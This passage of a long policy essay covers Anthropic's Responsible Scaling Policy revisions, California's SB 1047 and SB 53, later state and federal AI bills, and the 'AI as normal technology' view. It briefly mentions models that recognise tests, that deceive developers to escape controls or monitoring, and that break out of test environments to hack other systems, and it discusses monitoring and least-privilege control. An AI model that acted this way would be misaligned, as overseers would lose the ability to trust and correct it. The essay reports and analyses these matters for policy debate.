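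The company was also loosening some of its rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out chain of thought, the technique that Krueger and Hubinger had argued about a year earlier, and one set was not designed to provide the promised sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model's ability to replicate on its own no longer triggered level 3 safeguards automatically.

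Anthropic strengthened parts of the policy in 2024 and 2025 by adding thresholds for models that could speed up AI research. But in May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that requirements changed when they became inconvenient.

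The exception for competitors had also widened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached or was about to reach a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares its main clauses with the earlier ones, mostly following Williams and Freund.

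| Clause | Policy in 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | No general duty to stop; a promise to delay in two situations |
| Competitors | Anthropic starts from strong safeguards and may lower them if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead |
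| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current models | Requirements for the next level only |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A single, higher threshold; the case for safety becomes a recommendation |
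| Reporting | A "system card" describing each new model | Also a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap with specific, non-binding goals |

Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it can't yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

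Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation people worried about most in 2023. Anthropic can carry on in that case. If competitors' carelessness is a major part of its justification, it must say so in a risk report, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

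The new policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to show that even users backed by the most powerful states could not exploit or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. It also thinks developers should have to guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security research, log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, and test its models' alignment systematically. These measures are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

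The roadmap does contain goals that Anthropic can publicly fail to meet. One was to find more ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic can revise the goals, and it grades its own progress.

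The risk reports are probably the most substantial addition. In them, Anthropic must say how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and uses a chain of numbered claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Nothing like this existed in 2023. An outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

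### Why Anthropic gave up the duty to stop

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would be less able to do safety research or influence the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

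Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and given priority to competitiveness and growth, when it had hoped they would respond as models reached dangerous thresholds. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need were also beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND has a security standard, SL5, for stopping the most capable state hackers, but considers it "currently not possible" to meet.

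I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that the companies are partly responsible for political will. Amodei had often begun his essays by dismissing a pause, so Anthropic was blaming a political climate it had helped to create. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. The objection is fair, although nobody knows how much difference Anthropic could have made.

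The third reason is the most damaging to the original compromise. In 2023 ARC Evals had argued that optimists and pessimists could accept the same policy because tests would show when to stop. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway because it could afford them. It would be much harder to persuade a company to stop altogether on evidence like this, or to persuade its competitors to join it.

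The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and the accompanying duty to make a case for safety.

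### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz thinks it did. He accepts that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep its commitments, and says that almost nobody wanted the company to pause just because it had once said it would. But he objects that people had relied on those commitments when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. For many of them, he writes, responsible scaling policies were "a de facto compromise". He now thinks Anthropic should describe its plans as intentions.

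There is good evidence that people at Anthropic had encouraged this belief. When a critic said in an online discussion that the first policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger accused the critic of not having read it and quoted its line "we commit to pause the scaling". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member later used the same image to explain the change, writing that the new system relies on flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

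Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, agreed that the company and many of its staff had presented the early commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those responsible. He pointed out that the early versions were full of ambiguities and that Karnofsky had been consistent from the start. Karnofsky had called RSPs a robustly good compromise in 2023, and had since joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0.

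Williams and Freund disliked the update at first and warmed to it as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They had never thought a pause likely. But they say a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a risk report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while defending deployment will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

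Their three options leave out some intermediate ones that they suggest themselves. They say Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thinks the original policy was never very good. She says Anthropic focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals had already used Claude for fraud, and hackers had used it to steal Mexican government data. She sees version 3.0 as the company dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it is "open for business".

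This is a guess about motives, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish more about its risks. Khlaaf's complaint about priorities is stronger. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic says its other policies deal with harms short of catastrophe. But critics who share Khlaaf's priorities had little to lose when the 2023 compromise changed, because they had got little from it.

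### The research threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The April versions clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and allowed the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy doesn't cover. This favors a pause more strongly than the February text did, but it leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

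Version 3.4 also has a more precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models cross it if they replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares a year's improvement. If computing power and methods together normally multiply effective scale by nine in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

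*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model had probably not met the threshold by itself. METR, which had reviewed the unredacted August risk report, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was already 1.97 times the normal rate, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

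The 2025 policy would have required a model capable of this kind of acceleration to be secured against theft by states. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic has to pursue its security research, logging and testing, and report on them. It must delay only in the two situations described above. The situation in which it is far ahead probably doesn't apply, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

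Anthropic did delay training its next model, though. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company waited at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei, who by then was calling for the whole industry to slow down, described six weeks as very substantial in such a race. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is arguably too short to count, but it does weaken the claim that a company can't realistically slow down alone. It also shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down voluntarily, though it no longer promises to and outsiders can't predict when it will.

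### Did the compromise fail?

The compromise arguably failed because Anthropic removed the duty to stop as its models approached the thresholds at which that duty would have become burdensome. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka opened a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

When the duty to add safeguards took effect in 2025, Anthropic complied. It abandoned the duty to stop before any model had clearly forced the choice, because it expected not to want to honour that duty. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that the company dropped its duty when it began to bind. Abandoning the duty early was more honest than waiting. But a promise to stop only matters when the company would rather continue, so people who had accepted the promise in place of a pause lost nearly everything they had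 bargained for.

The argument that RSPs succeeded is that they became a model for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. RSPs also did fairly well by the standard Karnofsky describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls hoping that voluntary policies would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thinking that they might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

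However, the laws mostly adopted the RSPs' requirement to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Thomas says that the early policies were also meant to get rules of the form "if a model can do this, the developer must do that" into regulation, and that they "ultimately failed" to do so. People who wanted a pause had been offered a conditional one, and a duty to publish a framework is much less than that. Responsible scaling failed as a compromise with them, though it did get companies to disclose more.

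It is harder to say whether the world would have done better without the compromise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, argues that people used RSPs to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas asked him how the strength of the commitments had made regulation less likely, and defended the experiment by arguing that it had revealed a flaw in precise thresholds before anyone wrote them into law. That is a benefit, but the people who wanted a conditional pause still need another rule for when to stop, and version 3.0 doesn't provide one for a close race.

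## "Balanced" regulation, from California to Congress

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have turned part of the 2023 bargain into law. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic capabilities and take precautions if they found any. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53. Both Newsom and the bill's author said they were balancing safety against innovation.

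### A "light touch" bill with "extraordinary remedies"

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May, Wiener (2024) explained that the bill covered only models more capable than any then available, which would cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to test whether such a model could help cause mass casualties, for instance through a new biological weapon, or more than $500 million of damage through cybercrime. If it could, they would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, though not to eliminate it. They would also have to be able to shut the model down, but only while it was in their possession, so this duty would not apply to a model they had released openly.

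Only the state's attorney general could sue. The attorney general could seek damages if a model caused a catastrophe after its developer had failed to take reasonable precautions, and could ask a court to stop a developer that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener called his bill, SB 1047, "light touch safety regulation". To support this description, he listed stricter ideas he had rejected, including a state licence for releasing a frontier model, automatic liability for any damage, and a right for the public to sue. In a letter of 1 July, he called the bill "focused, narrow, and light touch". In August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he described its requirements as "modest and straightforward" and pointed out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended licensing to Congress. Wiener therefore placed his bill between licensing and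 the voluntary promises companies had already made.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that his bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil" and its remedies "extraordinary". The attorney general could impose a penalty of 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that had used $100 million of computing power. Executives would also have to describe a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener's reply to such complaints was that perjury means lying on purpose, but the firm was right that nobody could measure these risks well enough to swear to them comfortably.

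Much of the disagreement over whether SB 1047 was modest arose because the two sides compared it with different things. Wiener compared it with licensing, and it was light by that standard. Andreessen Horowitz compared it with existing software law, under which, by its account, regulation of developers was "effectively non-existent" until they released a product. The bill was unprecedented by that standard. Both comparisons were reasonable, but neither showed whether the bill was worth its costs.

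Andreessen Horowitz also argued about costs and benefits, saying the bill was unnecessary because making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. That is a weak argument, since criminal law mostly punishes attackers afterwards, and the threat of punishment may not deter somebody planning mass murder. Wiener argued that most leading developers already ran the tests he wanted, but that competition would tempt them to cut corners. Anthropic later retreated from its own duty to stop, which suggests he was right to worry.

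Some opponents made the bill sound much stricter than it was. A *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The Nation (2024) reported warnings that founders might go to jail over innocent paperwork mistakes, and accused some technology leaders of "blatantly misleading the public". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI opposed the bill on different grounds, arguing that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California.

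Other critics wanted different regulation. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, criticised the bill for addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Wiener answered that other California bills dealt with several of those harms. He also said that opponents were dismissing the bill's supporters as "doomers", and that SB 1047 was not about "Terminator"-style existential risks. He was concerned about new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid. This focus made the bill easier to defend, but it also meant that Wiener had to keep his distance from supporters who worried about human extinction.

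### The veto

The state Senate had passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, Fortune reported. Wiener amended the bill in August in response to industry criticism, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom disagreed with people who say "there's no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that regulating a technology still in its infancy would require "a delicate balance", and that SB 1047 was not the best approach. This put him between those who wanted no action and those who wanted the bill. His reasons for taking that position deserve to be answered on their merits.

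He first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Critics of responsible scaling policies had raised a similar concern a year earlier. The worry is fair, but a gap in a bill's coverage is normally a reason to extend the bill, and the veto left the large models without these rules too.

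His next objection was that the bill ignored how people used a system, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The objection makes sense for harms that depend on the use, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, but less sense for the harms in SB 1047, because a model that most customers use to draft emails might still help somebody design a pathogen.

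Finally, Newsom wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener had offered some in August, when he quoted an expert who had tested a leading model's knowledge of biological weapons and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Newsom was right that the state should learn more before setting detailed rules, but better evidence would have had to come from more testing, and he vetoed a bill that required it.

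Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied to the veto message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He said the safeguards and policies Newsom found stringent mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was, and following it. If that is right, the main requirements of SB 1047 were close to those Newsom signed into law a year later.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Their final report, published in June 2025, called for "targeted interventions" that balanced the technology's "benefits and material harms", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and he changed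 it to fit the report more closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those with large revenues |
| Testing | Must test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps against them | Must publish a framework explaining how they apply standards and best practices |
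| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages for a catastrophe if precautions were unreasonable | No new liability for the catastrophe itself |
| Reporting | Safety plans and incidents, to the attorney general | Frameworks, to the public; critical incidents, to the state's emergency services office |
| Penalties | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% (as of early August 2024) | A civil penalty for breaking the law's requirements |

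SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and, like SB 1047, provides for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. In the announcement (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), Newsom said California had proved it could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive. "This legislation strikes that balance," he said. He also called the law "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies", according to *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law Setting National Precedent*.

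Wiener's main concession was to drop the duty to act on test results. Under SB 1047, a developer that found a dangerous capability would have had to take reasonable steps to address it, and could have been liable if it didn't and people died. Under SB 53, the developer mainly has to tell the public how it manages such risks. SB 53 also left out the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and that cloud companies check large customers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in other states also turned from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047.

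### Whether the evidence had changed

Newsom had asked for better evidence, but the evidence had not become more reassuring by the time he signed SB 53, so the weaker law was harder to justify. Anthropic had already activated its level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, a danger that Wiener's opponents had called far-fetched the year before.

Legislators did know more about what developers could manage. More developers had published safety frameworks, so a law could require something that companies had already shown they could write. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees signs of a consensus around publishing and implementing such frameworks. It notes that the modest state bills, which mirrored industry practice, became law while the strictest failed. This is decent evidence that SB 53 was workable, but not that disclosure is enough.

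SB 53 also fails two of the tests in the veto message. It focuses on large developers, so like SB 1047 it can miss a small but dangerous model, and its duties don't depend on whether people use a model for something risky. A badly aimed law does less damage when it is easy to obey, but if that justifies SB 53, then the real objection to SB 1047 was its burden on developers. The argument about a false sense of security applies at least as well to SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish information.

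The stricter alternative had clearly changed, from licensing in 2024, when SB 1047 was under debate, to SB 1047 itself in 2025. That made SB 53 look balanced even to people who hadn't read it. If Wiener had introduced a licensing bill in 2024 and SB 1047 only after that bill was vetoed, SB 1047 might have been seen as the balanced successor.

The concessions did not satisfy everyone, either. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, described SB 53 in a headline as "Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes". But Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest names had put millions into a last attempt to stop it. A legislator who took continued opposition as a sign that the bill was still too extreme would have had to weaken it again.

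The case for SB 53 as the best law available is much stronger. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener needed his signature. SB 53 gives the public and the state information they didn't have before, and other states could build on it.

### Balancing as a legislator's job

Newsom's defenders can say that legislators are supposed to weigh costs against benefits, not minimise one kind of risk regardless of the consequences. By Newsom's count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the interests of people who work for them or benefit from their products matter too. American courts also require some balancing, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because its burdens on interstate commerce outweighed its benefits to California.

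This is a good defence of balancing, but it doesn't support choosing the midpoint between two bills. Suppose a rule would cost developers $1 billion, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. If the reduction is one in a hundred, legislators should pass the rule even if everyone calls it extreme, and if it is one in a million, they should reject the rule even if it is the mildest proposal.

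A politician who claims to have struck a balance should therefore be able to say roughly what was on each side. Newsom's veto message includes no estimate of how much SB 1047 would have reduced the risk or hindered innovation. Precise numbers were hardly available, but even a rough account would have let people see whether he doubted the danger, doubted that the bill would reduce it, or thought the bill would hinder innovation too much. Each objection would call for a different bill.

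Legislative compromise can also improve a bill. Wiener published an outline five months before he introduced SB 1047, and when researchers and small companies then told him that the wording might cover people he had not meant to regulate, he offered to clarify it. A change like that corrects a mistake, whichever side asks for it. Dropping liability was different, since some people opposed liability precisely because it would have worked as intended.

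### New York, Illinois and the fight over pre-emption

New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing power.

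Illinois went further with SB 315, signed into law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Later in 2026, the lawmakers behind all three state laws jointly asked the leading companies to agree to slow down until safety research caught up, in a release from Wiener's office titled *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

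Meanwhile Congress was arguing over whether states should be allowed to pass such laws at all. Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how a Senate committee required states to comply with the ban if they wanted broadband money. The attempt failed in July. By November, Republicans were circulating new pre-emption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

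Supporters of pre-emption also presented it as moderate. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted federal rules to replace what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies have a real interest in not following fifty sets of rules. Dario Amodei called the ten-year ban "too blunt" and asked Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk.

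On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year override of state laws. Comparing overrides only by length, which makes three years look moderate beside ten, leaves out how strong the federal rules would be. A bill could be strict by federal standards and still leave people with less protection than their state had given them.

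In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock judged that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping override of state laws made it "net-negative as written". A critic in the Washington Examiner similarly complained that the draft would replace a minimum set by states with a maximum set by Washington.

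Some of the weaknesses were in the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, left out cases where a model deceived its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks later included such cases, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

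That version, the FRONTIER Act, also narrowed the override. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. A new official in the Commerce Department would license private organisations to check developers' work. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), presented the bill as a commonsense national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it an improvement but objected to the remaining override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

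One frontier developer suggested another bargain, in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws and then stop states from adding to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up review of that proposal, pointed out that the plan's tests would matter only to the extent that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the staff to keep up. The institute also thought that the other duties needed liability for severe harm to give them consequences, and that the plan dealt with liability in a single sentence of principle. California had also given up liability to pass SB 53.

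### The federal bills of late 2026

By the end of the year, the proposals in Congress were much stronger, and lawmakers could cite new evidence. Bullock traces the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Officials in the Trump administration who had spent months dismissing such risks began to take them seriously. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In September Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years, the kind of language Wiener had avoided in 2024.

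Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Jacobs, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day and a draft in early December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for Transformer. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The article calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

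The bills differ in who tests the models and how strictly they regulate developers. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

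Supporters praised these bills in much the same terms as earlier, weaker ones, so a voter who heard only the adjectives would not have known that the proposals had changed. ARC Evals had used "pragmatic" in 2023 for voluntary policies. Wiener used "light touch" in 2024 for compulsory tests backed by lawsuits, and "commonsense guardrails" in 2025 for a law mostly about disclosure. Schiff's office, in a release carried by the Targeted News Service, promised "commonsense regulations" from MONITOR, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Wiener had rejected licensing, among other ideas, in 2024 as "too harsh and limiting". Hashim and colleagues also say that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, so it was hardly a radical proposal by December 2026.

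The sponsors of SAFE put less weight on being in the middle. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, said companies ought to show they had "done their homework" before wide release, and that Utah and other states should be able to set their own safeguards. People can argue with these claims about who should have to prove what without first agreeing on where the extremes are.

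Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three, and that its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. AI had changed a lot in the 14 months between SB 53 and their writing, so the delay is a serious weakness in a bill meant to keep up with AI.

It was also unclear which of these bills could pass. Obernolte had co-led the July version of FRONTIER, which limited new state laws, but he was not formally a sponsor of the revised version, which dropped those limits. Trahan said they were still talking. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

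## "Normal technology" and other alternatives to utopia and doom

Some writers reject both the promise and the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in most domains, and don't want AI policy to depend on whether it arrives. The federal bills of late 2026 are based on the premise that a company may soon build a model too dangerous to release, and these writers think governments should be preparing for something else.

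*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is probably the most influential statement of this view. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote it as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. Their sense of "normal" includes technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea, which they find in both "utopian and dystopian visions", that AI is like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

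### How the argument runs

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies then have to turn the methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change before anyone gets the full benefit. Each stage can only go so fast, so they expect the economic effects to take decades. Electric power spread in the same way. Factory owners spent years experimenting with layouts and training before their productivity rose, according to an article about the essay on the business news site Quartz.

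*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gave some evidence that AI was following the same pattern. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In surveys, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished such figures from the number of people who merely have access to a chatbot, which can reach hundreds of millions almost at once.

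Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, because human power comes mostly from tools and institutions rather than intelligence, and people can withhold these from an AI system. *AI as Normal Technology* lists many methods of control, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that checks invoices but has no authority to make payments can't empty the company's account through intelligence alone. It could do so if it found a flaw in the software or talked an employee into helping, so it matters that Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the guide they write that control without alignment,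 meaning without first giving AI the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and be wary of nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands. Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to get. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months unless governments kept tightening them. Governments could instead help hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA, and these measures would help whether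 or not an attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every restriction, and they think tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

They also point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. It later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

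Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, however, that the case for resilience doesn't follow from slow adoption. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, even if a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around AI. So their view of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their best example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have been far better than unaided people for years, and defenders have gained from them even though anyone can download them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a time in the early years of internet attacks, when teenagers brought down major websites.

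### Whether this is a middle position

The "normal technology" view and other alternatives to utopia and doom are claims about how fast AI will change society and how hard it is to control. They cannot be derived by averaging other people's views, and only evidence about adoption and control can show whether they are true.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology". Many readers looked for a position between the two. In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing them may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because they rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2028, but also expects society to have decades to adapt, has to explain what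 will delay the effects for so long.

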